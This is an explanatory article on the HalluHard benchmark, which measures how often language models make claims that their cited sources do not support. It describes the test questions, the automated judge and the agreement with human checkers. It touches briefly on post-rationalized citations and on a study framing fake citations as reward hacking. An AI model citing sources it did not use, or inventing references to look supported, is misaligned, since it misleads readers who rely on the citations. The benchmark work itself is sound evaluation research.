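# Web search, real citations and unsupported claims: the HalluHard finding

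## What did HalluHard test, and what did it report?

HalluHard is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) that measures how often AI language models make claims that their cited sources do not support. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HALLUHARD* that models with a web search tool seldom cited unverifiable sources, at least on the research questions, where the paper counts these separately. Many of the models' claims still went beyond what the sources contained, and even the best performer tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

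### Hallucination, search and citations

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly. It stores what it learned in its parameters, which are billions of numbers that don't record where each fact came from. When a user asks for the year of an obscure court ruling, the model can produce a plausible year whether or not the correct one appeared in its training text. Researchers call a fluent, confident statement that has no basis a hallucination.

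Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of support from either the text the model is given or what it learned in training. If a model is asked to summarise a report and adds claims that aren't in it, that is an "in-context" hallucination. A statement that departs from what the model learned in training is an "in-parameter" hallucination. They distinguish hallucination from similar-looking faults, such as irrelevant search results, outdated training data and arithmetic errors.

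Testing a model's answers against its training data is difficult because outsiders mostly cannot inspect that data. An earlier benchmark, HalluLens, used Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most leading models had trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model writing a long answer may draw on other texts, so a mismatch with a Wikipedia article does not prove that it made anything up. In HalluHard, they instead require the model to name its source, so that anyone can check that the source exists as described and supports what the model attributes to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

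Whether a citation supports a claim is an imperfect measure of whether the claim is correct. A model might state something correct that it learned from one textbook but cite another, and HalluHard would count that against the model. This is arguably the right way to score an answer for a lawyer or doctor who has to rely on the reference.

When a model has a web search tool, it writes a query and the provider's search system returns links and text. The text joins the model's context, which is the material it can draw on while it writes. The model can then copy a title or page number from a search result instead of reconstructing it from memory, and it may also have some of the source's own words. It was reasonable to hope that this would eliminate both invented references and invented content.

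### Why search looked like the answer

The best evidence for that hope came from short factual questions. SimpleQA, a test OpenAI published in 2024, consists of questions with a single undisputed answer. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, an earlier OpenAI model with search, and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. ("Thinking" means that the model works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers.) SimpleQA's creators estimated that about 3% of its questions are faulty, so the highest realistic score is near 97%, about two percentage points above that of GPT-5-thinking with search.

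Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that language models no longer hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

A search tool suits questions of this type very well. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes Google's 1,000-question revision of the test, in which 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people, 19% are numbers and 15% are places. One good web page can usually answer such a question. The scoring is also lenient. In Epoch AI's version, a second model looks for the correct piece of information in the response, so a response with the right date and a doubtful detail beside it can still pass. Wrong guesses are not penalized, and Epoch AI has told models this since August 2026 because some used to decline most of the questions (Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82%). The resulting accuracy score shows how often a model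 can produce a fact, but gives little idea of how much else in a longer answer a reader could trust.

The top score is somewhat lower on a newer test of factual answers with search. The test is one of four benchmarks in the FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) released. The data science platform Kaggle runs the suite's public leaderboard, and some of the questions are kept private. In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search benchmark with 85.56%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between 85.56% and 95.1% does not mean that models had become worse.

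Hallucinations also seemed to be becoming rare in long answers. On LongFact, a benchmark in which a judge checks each fact in a long answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing. Fan and colleagues attributed this to the subjects, which the web covers extensively. Other researchers had found higher rates for people and things without a Wikipedia page. There was still no test that required long answers on thinly documented subjects and stayed hard even with a search engine.

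### The questions and the conversations

Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad, Nicolas Flammarion and Maksym Andriushchenko built HalluHard to fill that gap. They work at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center in Germany. C4DT's *HalluHard*, an entry in the project catalogue of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, describes the benchmark as designed to maximise difficulty. Its rates are therefore a poor guide to how often users will get unsupported claims when they ask ordinary questions.

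The benchmark has 950 seed questions, each of which opens a conversation. They cover four fields where mistakes have serious consequences and much of the relevant information is "niche", by which Fan and colleagues mean that it rarely appears in training data. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

The 250 legal questions come mostly from a 2025 study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. Fan and colleagues reused the types that invite an open-ended answer, such as bar exam questions and questions about changes in the law. They also had a language model write 50 questions in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student checked these questions. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before the assault, the mechanic spoke of leaving to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model has to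 say whether this testimony is admissible.

GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote the 250 research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv. Half of the papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half are famous, with more than 1,000. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so that the tested models would probably have seen them in training. GPT-5-mini also wrote the 250 medical questions, in the style of a written exam, from clinical guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England. A typical medical question asks about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, including their mechanism, targets and examples.

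The questions draw on older material, so a model without search is not at a disadvantage from missing recent news. Search can still give models access to the wording and details of documents that already existed when they were trained.

The example questions in the paper do not name the documents they came from. One asks how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for data on the time until an event, deals with subjects whose outcome nobody observed. A model can answer that from any of hundreds of sources, so there is no answer key like SimpleQA's. Each claim is judged against the source the model cites for it.

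The 200 coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. Programmers seldom cite literature for a line of code, so Fan and colleagues checked whether the answers tried to install packages, import modules, or use functions or arguments that do not exist. One example is a call to `read_jsonl` in pandas, a widely used Python library that has no such function. The coding results count toward the benchmark's averages but do not measure anything about citations.

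Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers the seed question, then a second language model, playing the user, reads the exchange and writes a natural follow-up. The tested model receives the whole conversation with the new question and answers it, and the cycle repeats once. Fan, Delsad and colleagues' project page *HalluHard* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks what it means for a model to hallucinate, then asks for a simple benchmark to test it, and then, finding that benchmark too simple, asks about open-ended answers.

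Every question, including follow-ups, comes with an instruction to cite sources. In the legal version, every sentence that relies on an authority or an outside factual source must end with an inline citation, the citation should point to the exact passage, and the reference list at the end may include only sources cited in the text. This demanding format pushes a model to attach a specific source to nearly everything it says, including things it might otherwise have stated in general terms. In arguing for the method, the paper also mentions verbatim quotations from the sources, but the printed instruction does not call for them, though they would have made checking much easier.

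The follow-up turns let Fan and colleagues see whether early mistakes spread. In the three cited fields, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on, and the researchers suggest that models build on their own earlier errors. In the research conversations, between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of the wrong references from the first turn came back later. Since most did not, copying probably accounts for only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also be harder because they ask for more detail. In coding, the rate fell over the three turns, and the researchers noticed that requests tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

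### How much of it the researchers judged

Checking a claim against the full text of a source takes time and money, so Fan and colleagues judged a sample. In each of the three cited fields, they used 100 of the 250 conversations and randomly drew up to five claims from each of the three answers in a conversation, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model in each field. The number was often lower because some answers contained fewer than five checkable claims. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the legal questions, it ranged from 1,184 to 1,454, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In coding, they judged all 600 answers from the 200 conversations and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a single invented element.

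The researchers drew a fixed number of claims so that a few long answers could not dominate a model's score. This cap gives most answers the same weight. It does not fully remove the advantage of caution, because a model that makes only safe, general claims will still do better than one that gives details.

The paper reports its averages without error margins. If 1,500 claims were independent, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of about 2.3 percentage points either way. Claims from the same conversation are related, so the true margin is wider. Differences of one or two points between models therefore mean little, but the effects of search are far larger.

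### The averages

No model did well without search. Fan and colleagues tested 15 configurations without it, and average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Larger models in the same family hallucinated less. The standard GPT-5 averaged 71.8%, which fell to 64.8% with thinking switched on. Thinking did not help every model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek had about the same rate with and without it.

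The paper reports results with search for only two models. The researchers left out Google's Gemini models because the automated judge could not open the links their search tool returned, and they left out the models with downloadable weights because the interfaces they used for those models had no built-in search. The table gives the published averages alongside averages for law, research and medicine alone, which are calculated from the paper's results for each field.

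| Model | Web search | Average, all four fields | Average, three cited fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 60.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 38.2% | 45.7% |

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in half and GPT-5.2-thinking's by a bit under a third. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower rate of the two without search but the higher rate with it. The published average weights each field equally, even though coding is scored by whole answers and the other fields by individual claims. When coding is excluded, search helped Claude Opus 4.5 more than the published average suggests, while GPT-5.2-thinking still failed on nearly half of its cited claims. The paper's summary gives a rate of roughly 30% for both models, which slightly understates the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking.

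These models date from late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 (November) and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (December). By March 2026, newer models from OpenAI and Google were already on the leaderboards that Doroshenko follows. The 30% figure measures one model at one time, on questions the researchers picked for their difficulty.

The 30% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with search is also easy to misread. In the three cited fields, Fan and colleagues measured how many individual claims had a citation that did not hold up, and a typical answer contains several claims. They did not measure how many claims were incorrect, so the 30% includes true statements that cite the wrong source or add a detail the source does not contain, as well as falsehoods. The Decoder reported the result as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases.

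## What is the difference between a real source and a supported claim?

HalluHard's two checks are stricter than most readers would guess, which affects how bad a 30% hallucination rate is.

### The two checks

The first check is for what Fan and colleagues call reference grounding, which requires that the source exist online and that every detail in the citation match the record. An appendix to their paper contains the rules for legal questions that they gave to the judge, the automated pipeline that issues the verdicts. For a court case, the details include the names of the parties in the right order, the volume and page of the law reports, the court and the year. For an article, they include the author, title, publication, year and page range. Fan and colleagues describe the rules for research and medicine as similar.

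The judge checks only the details the model gave, but one wrong detail fails the citation. A citation too vague to identify a single source also fails. If the judge can work out which case the model probably meant, it may note the correction, but the verdict is still "no".

The second check, content grounding, requires the source to fully support every part of what the model attributes to it. The judge must not infer details that the source leaves unstated or "round up" a partial match. A paraphrase passes if it is clearly equivalent to the original and adds no detail or certainty. There is no middle grade, so a mostly supported claim gets the same "no" as a claim whose source is about something else.

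Some statements get neither a yes nor a no. A statement counts as an abstention, not a hallucination, if the model admits that it could not check a source or mentions a source without attributing anything to it. A claim also does not count as a hallucination if a website blocks the judge, which is more lenient than the treatment of sources that the judge cannot find.

### The possible outcomes

HalluHard's two yes-or-no checks produce three possible combinations instead of four, because a claim that fails the reference check automatically fails the content check.

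The middle example in the table comes from a US court filing that Verma (2026) reproduces in *Is this Citation on Point?* The filing correctly identifies *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real 2003 decision, but attributes to it a quotation about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise that isn't in the opinion. The last example uses a paper title that Fan and colleagues invented for a side experiment on how models respond to questions about things that don't exist.

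| Cited source | Claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and correctly identified | Fully supported | A 2016 physics review by Doršner and colleagues, cited for the effect of hypothetical particles called leptoquarks on a rare particle decay, which the review discusses | Passes both checks |
| Real and correctly identified | Not fully supported | *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, cited for a quotation that is not in the opinion | Content-only failure |
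| Cannot be found, or wrongly identified | Not assessed | "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", an invented title, cited for any claim at all | Reference failure, which also counts as a content failure |

The failure is automatic because support is a relation between a claim and a particular text. When nobody can identify the text, there is nothing to compare the claim with. A claim credited to an invented paper may well be true, and real papers may support it, but the model has not pointed the reader to any of them. If the judge tested the claim against the closest real paper it could find, the verdict would depend on the judge's guess, and the model would get credit for the judge's research. Two careful readers given only a common surname and a year might settle on different papers.

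If a citation has a small mistake, such as one wrong digit, a reader can often still find the source and check whether it supports the claim. Under the rule, HalluHard records a content failure without making that check, so its content failure rates include claims the judge never compared with a source. Content-only failures are the better measure of how often models misdescribe real sources.

### A real paper with a wrong description

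Fan and colleagues illustrate a content-only failure with the claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gathers "challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The source cited is the paper that introduced the test. That paper exists and the citation details are correct, so the claim passes the reference check.

Most of the description is also right. The cited paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), presents 4,326 fact-seeking questions. They are challenging because the question writers kept only those for which at least one of four trial answers, mostly from GPT-4 models, was wrong. They are also diverse, with 858 on science and technology, 709 on politics and 550 on art.

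The word "time-sensitive" makes the claim wrong. Wei and colleagues required questions whose answers would not change over time. Question writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season might change the answer, but they could ask who her partner is in season 13. They also could not add "as of 2023" to a question. The source therefore contradicts one part of the claim, so the whole claim fails.

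The judge's verdict seems right, even though about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and many of its questions concern a particular year. "Time-sensitive" normally means likely to go out of date, and Wei and colleagues refer to a different benchmark, FreshQA, for fast-changing knowledge.

The mistake is also easy to miss, because the rule about stable answers appears in the paper's account of how the questions were written, not in its abstract. Someone who confirmed that the paper exists and read only the abstract would find nothing wrong.

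*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, would grade this claim more harshly than an ordinary overreach. Its judge chooses between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. If a quotation from the source contradicts any point in a claim, the verdict is contradiction, even if the quotation supports the other points. HalluHard gives the same "no" to a claim that its source contradicts and to one that adds a harmless detail, a difference that would matter to a doctor.

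Some researchers would not call the SimpleQA claim a citation error. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying references in scientific papers, defines a "citation hallucination" as a plausible reference that matches no valid scholarly record, and the SimpleQA citation does not fit that definition. Verma uses separate words for the two failures, fabrication and misrepresentation. In medical publishing, an unsupported claim is usually called a "quotation error". Baethge and Jergas (2025) examine such errors by human writers in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. One study can therefore report a low rate of "hallucinated citations" while HalluHard reports a high hallucination rate, even for the same answers.

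### Truth, source quality and reliance

The *Zubulake* filing contains an unsupported claim that is still broadly correct. Its invented quotation reflects legal principles that, as Verma notes, the *Zubulake* decisions do discuss. A lawyer could agree with the sentence and still be wrong to quote it as part of that opinion.

A claim can also match its source and still be false. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A model could cite either site's date and pass both of HalluHard's checks, but at most one date can be right.

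A more troubling example is bixonimania, an eye disease that researchers in Sweden made up to see whether AI systems would recognise it as fake. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server, a site for papers that no reviewer has checked. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the false information, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

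A chatbot that cited one of those reports and described it accurately would have had a real source and a supported claim, even though the disease is imaginary. The server has since taken the reports down, so the same citation might fail today, but only because the judge could not find the report.

The two checks also do not measure the quality of the source. Fan and colleagues tell the judge to prefer official court sites and reputable databases when it verifies a legal citation, but they do not ask it to mark down a poor source. A model that accurately describes a blog post scores as well as one that accurately describes a clinical trial. This matters in law because a decision remains on record after a higher court has overruled it. Lawyers also consider whether a decision binds the court they are addressing, and Verma acknowledges that a simple test of support leaves this out.

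A supported claim may not have come from the source cited for it, either. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of Germany. One of its retrieved documents contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may take the answer from that document, or it may produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite the document because it gives the same answer. The answer and the citation look identical in both cases.

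Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization, and their experiments suggest that it is common. They call a citation "faithful" only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote. HalluHard tests only whether the document supports the statement.

Fan and colleagues blur this distinction when they argue for their method. If readers can find the source and verify the passage, they treat that as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. This evidence is weak for familiar facts, because thousands of documents contain them and a model with a search tool can look for a suitable one after making the claim. Where the model got a claim matters little to a reader who wants to confirm it, but matters more to someone who wants to predict what the model will do when its memory and its sources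 conflict.

### Earlier versions of the test

The content check closely resembles Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google formalised in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

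In a conversation, a checker has to read a reply in context, as a complete statement, before comparing it with the source. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The statement to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Rashkin and colleagues told their human raters to accept an output only if the source supported all of it. An output that changed slight details or left out important context did not qualify.

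With AIS, Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether a statement was true, and they left the quality of the source to other measures. HalluHard's content check is limited in the same two ways. AIS had no equivalent of the reference check because the systems in the study worked from an article, passage or table that the researchers had supplied, and so could not invent a source.

By 2023, commercial search products were writing full answers with links, and researchers turned the AIS test into scores for them. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two such scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

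Precision is (*F* + *P*) / *N*, where *N* is the total number of citations and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when that statement's citations fully support it together and none does alone. Suppose an answer makes three statements. The first cites two pages that each support a different half of it, the second cites a page that does not support it, and the third cites nothing. Recall is 1/3, and precision is (0 + 2) / 3, or 2/3.

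Liu and colleagues relied on human raters, which is slow and expensive. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both scores, recall and precision, in a benchmark called ALCE. They used a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first implies the second and 0 otherwise. For recall, they joined all the passages that a statement cites and checked whether the combined text implies the statement. If it does not, none of the citations counts toward precision. If it does, a citation still doesn't count when its passage does not support the statement alone and the other cited passages together do.

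Gao and colleagues scored the answers' correctness separately, so that a well-cited wrong answer would not look like a good one. ALCE became a common benchmark, and *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reused it.

HalluHard's hallucination rate is closer to the reverse of citation precision than to the reverse of citation recall. Its judge examines only claims that come with a citation, so an uncited sentence does not count against the model, although it would lower citation recall. Fan and colleagues rely on their instruction to cite everything to keep models from avoiding the judge by leaving out citations. HalluHard also tests whether the cited source exists. ALCE did not need to measure this because its systems choose citations from a fixed collection of passages, whereas a model that writes references from memory can cite a paper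 that does not exist.

### Hard cases

HalluHard's rules give some odd results in borderline cases. One answer cited a 1992 article by Heller and Hollabaugh as pages 637–644, but the publisher's record has 637–645. The judge rejected the reference, so the claim counts as a hallucination under HalluHard's rules. A human checker accepted the citation, and any reader could have found the article with it. If HalluHard's rules for research questions match its printed rules for legal questions on this point, the judge applied them correctly.

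*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a more forgiving rule. It counts a wrong detail as a fabrication only if the citation then identifies a different work, and as an ordinary error otherwise. This definition is closer to what most people mean by a fake reference.

A wrong page can do harm in law, where a citation usually gives the exact page that supports the point. Verma took genuine citations and changed only that page. One cited a 1993 decision about investments in a Donald Trump casino for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Those words are on page 364, but the altered citation gives page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City.

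HalluHard's rules might accept that citation. They require the page to be valid and to belong to the cited case, which page 371 does. The judge then compares the claim with the opinion, which contains the words seven pages earlier. A slip that is harmless to the reader can therefore fail, while one that leads to the wrong passage may pass, depending on how the judge interprets "valid".

A paraphrase is harder to judge when it is more specific than its source. One answer recommended helping students who struggle with physics by asking guiding questions such as "What principle applies here?", and cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. Dweck writes about struggle as a way to learn, but the physics questions are not in the book. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim. Another judge, which used OpenAI's web search, accepted it and treated the questions as illustrations.

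Fan and colleagues list this case as an error by their own judge. But the printed rules forbid a paraphrase from adding specificity, and the physics questions are plainly an addition, so the judge seems to have followed the rules more closely than the people who marked it wrong. *Verifiable by Construction* usefully distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the source from claims that add a point the source doesn't mention. The physics questions are a fairly harmless addition. Changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" would be an overstatement, and could matter much more in a medical answer.

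In another case the judge was too lenient. A model cited a court opinion on whether "Fish-Fri", a brand name of the food company Zatarain's, merely described the product. The model used the opinion to support a general rule about when puns count as descriptive, and HalluHard's judge accepted the claim. A human checker objected that the opinion contains no such rule and that the model had generalised from it. The checker was right under a ban on inference, although lawyers generalise from decisions all the time. American legal writers can do this openly with signals such as "see" and "cf.", which, as Verma explains, show whether a source supports a point directly or by analogy. The printed rules for content grounding don't allow for such signals, so a model that marked its inference with "cf." could still fail.

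AIS allows more inference than HalluHard does. Rashkin and colleagues use a short Wikipedia passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month *Wonderwall Music* came out. They accept it as support for the statement that he was 25 at the time, although the passage does not mention his age. HalluHard's ban on details that are "not explicitly stated" would, if taken literally, exclude even that subtraction.

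When a claim rests on two sources, the verdict depends on how the judge divides the sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health, citing one source, and lowers cholesterol, citing another. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but Liu and colleagues accept both citations because the sources support it together. HalluHard's judge extracts one reference at a time, so both claims pass if it pairs each source with its own half of the sentence and fail if it pairs each with the full sentence. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, explicitly divides the sentence and assigns each citation only the words it covers.

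Dividing the sentence does not help when a conclusion depends on all the sources together. Rashkin and colleagues mention the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films, which is 558 minutes (178 + 179 + 201). If a model took each film's running time from a different page and cited all three, the total would be correct and anyone could check it by addition. But no single page would contain the total, so under HalluHard's rules the claim would fail against each source.

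## How does HalluHard judge the two, and how reliable are its verdicts?

Applying these rules to the whole benchmark by hand would have been impractical. Each of the 17 tested configurations produced up to 4,500 claims for checking in the three cited fields. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 research claims, the work took around 10 hours because the students had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. At that pace, checking 4,500 claims would take about 375 hours.

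The verdicts come from a multi-step automated judge that relies on GPT-5-mini with thinking switched on. The same model, with minimal reasoning, was also among those tested, and 92.6% of its research claims failed without search. That failure rate is only weak evidence against it as a judge, because comparing a claim with a passage is much easier than recalling the passage from memory. However, a fairly small model is still being used to assess much larger ones.

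### From an answer to a verdict

The judge starts by extracting atomic claims from the answer. Each claim pairs one source with one thing the answer attributes to it. In the legal version, a language model copies the relevant snippet word for word, then records the name of the authority and the rule or finding credited to it. Sources that the answer only lists, or mentions under "see also", do not count. If the citations are all at the end, the model may use them only when a number or short name clearly ties each one to a sentence.

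These limits stop the judge from testing a statement against a source that the answer never linked to it. They also benefit models that cite carelessly. An answer that makes ten statements and ends with an unnumbered bibliography could yield no claims, so nothing in it would count against the model.

Extraction seems to be the most dependable step. In the ten answers that the students checked, the judge found 128 claims, including every claim the students had found. Both students had found 120 of the 128, one student had missed four, and both had missed three. The remaining one should not have been extracted.

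For each claim, a language model then writes a web search query and sends it to Serper, a commercial service that supplies Google results to software. Serper returns five candidate sources. If the model decides the evidence is insufficient, it refines the query and searches again, up to a limit of five searches and 25 results per claim. In each round, the model picks a few sources to read in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.

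A handful of full documents can easily run to tens of thousands of words. The judge cuts them into blocks and keeps only the blocks that seem most relevant, up to a total of roughly 1,500 words. It selects them with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

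similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The score reflects shared subject matter but doesn't show whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, so that is judged in the next step.

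The judging model reads the claim alongside the selected blocks and answers yes, no or "not applicable" for each of the two checks, with a short explanation. If it cannot decide, the claim goes to a fallback, a language model that runs its own web searches and chooses which pages to open. The paper does not report how often the fallback was used. That figure would be useful because the fallback works much like one of the rival judges that Fan and colleagues compare with their own.

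The hallucination rate for a model is then:

*H* = (hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims) × 100%

HalluHard uses a simpler procedure for code. A function that looks invented may be defined earlier in the same answer, and a web search for that function alone would find nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore give GPT-5-mini the entire answer along with web search. The model stops looking for each kind of invention once it finds an example, so an answer with one invented function counts the same as an answer with twenty.

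### When one failure becomes two

Under the dependency rule, a reference that fails also fails the content check. Every hallucinated claim should therefore have a content failure, and the hallucination rate should equal the content failure rate.

In the research results, the two rates differ by only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points across the four configurations for which Fan and colleagues report both. The judge probably marked some references as failed and then recorded their content as "not applicable" instead of "no". These mistakes are too few to affect the totals much.

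The rule also magnifies the judge's own mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects a reference whose source supports the claim, it automatically gets the content verdict wrong too. The content figures therefore include errors from misreading sources and from failing to identify them.

### Claims that the judge cannot settle

An answer that admits uncertainty about a source can avoid a penalty at two stages. In the extraction step, the model is instructed to skip hedges and statements about the answer itself. If one is extracted anyway, the judge must first check for an abstention, and if it finds one, it stops and records no hallucination.

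Inaccessible pages are harder to judge. The judge is instructed to excuse a claim if the site blocks it or the page returns a 404 error. A 404 means that the server has no page at that address, which can happen because someone moved the page or because the address was made up. If a citation gives a title or a case name, the judge can search for that and fail the citation when nothing matches. But if a citation is little more than a link, the judge could mistake an invented source for a technical problem.

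Fan and colleagues do not state whether the hallucination rate includes claims whose sources the judge could not open, or how many such claims there were. The word "verifiable" in their formula suggests that they leave these claims out. If the judge marks 300 of 1,000 claims as hallucinated and cannot open the sources for another 100, the rate is 30% with those 100 in the denominator and 33.3% without them.

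### Snippets and full text

Most earlier work on long answers used SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a judge released with the LongFact benchmark. SAFE also splits an answer into separate facts and searches for each one through Serper. A model writes each query based on the fact and the results so far, and after five rounds it decides whether the results support the fact.

SAFE reads only the short snippet and page details that Serper returns for each result. This works well for facts that appear in encyclopedias, because the snippet often contains the whole fact, but badly when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long document. SAFE may then reject a supported claim because Serper never returned the right passage, or accept an unsupported one because an ambiguous snippet seemed to confirm it.

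For example, one claim cited the leptoquark review by Doršner and colleagues for an effect on a rare particle decay. SAFE's snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general, so SAFE answered no and noted that it had not retrieved the full text. HalluHard's judge opened the review, found a discussion of this decay and answered yes, as the human checkers had.

Access to full text explains only part of the judge's advantage over SAFE. Fan and colleagues looked at the claims where their judge gave the right content verdict and SAFE did not. They attributed half of these cases to missing context and the rest to how strictly each judge treated wording.

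### Agreement with people

To test their judge, Fan and colleagues had the two students independently extract and label the claims in ten answers to research questions. They then compared three automated judges with the students' consensus: their own, SAFE, and an OpenAI model that searches the web by itself. One person also reviewed 100 of their own judge's verdicts on legal claims.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
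|---|---|---|
| Research: human vs human | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Research: HalluHard's judge vs humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| Research: OpenAI with web search vs humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Research: SAFE vs humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| Law: HalluHard's judge vs one human | 94% | 86% |

The judge did best on content and slightly worse than the OpenAI model on references. It took about as long as the OpenAI model and cost about a third as much. The searches for all ten answers cost about 11 cents, and GPT-5-mini accounted for the rest of the cost.

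All three automated judges agreed with the students about references more often than the students agreed with each other. The most likely explanation is that Fan and colleagues scored the judges only on claims where the students agreed. The students' percentages fit 100 agreements out of 107 claims on references and 99 out of 107 on content. The judges' percentages then correspond to whole numbers of agreements out of 100 on references (97, 98 and 94) and out of 99 on content (87, 84 and 81).

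If so, the judges got an easier test than the humans. On each of the eight claims where the students disagreed about content, a yes-or-no verdict would match exactly one of them. Over all 107 claims, the judge's average agreement with an individual student would be (87 + 4) / 107, or 85%. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so the gap between the judge and a human checker would be about 7.5 percentage points instead of the 4.6 in the table.

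On content, HalluHard's judge beat the OpenAI model by only three claims and SAFE by only six. Its use of full text, which is clearly better than snippets, plausibly explains the lead over SAFE. Its lead over the OpenAI model could easily be chance.

### How far a small sample can go

The 95% confidence interval for the content figure, based on 87 agreements out of 99, is about 80% to 93%. For law, with 86 agreements out of 100, it is about 78% to 92%. These ranges are too narrow for the research claims, because those claims all came from ten answers, and claims in the same answer tend to share sources and mistakes.

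The legal check is a sensible addition, and its similar results in a different field are reassuring, but it is a weaker test. The annotator had internet access and was supposed to verify each claim independently, but the task was to agree or disagree with an existing verdict. People tend to accept a verdict that comes with a plausible explanation, so 86% may be a little high.

Fan and colleagues report no such comparison for the medical questions or for code. The medical prompts resemble the legal ones, so the judge may do about as well on them. But clinical guidelines, unlike physics papers, make recommendations that depend on age, dose and stage of disease, so the strict rule about partial support would often apply.

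Another objection is that raw agreement makes no correction for luck. Two checkers who both reject most claims will often agree even if neither has read the source. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each checker's verdict is yes or no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

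The paper gives neither kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, nor the share of claims that failed in the ten answers, so these examples use assumed rejection rates. If the judge and the humans each rejected half of the claims, chance agreement would be 50%, and their 87.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. If they each rejected 80%, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and kappa would drop to 0.62. If they each rejected 90%, kappa would be 0.33.

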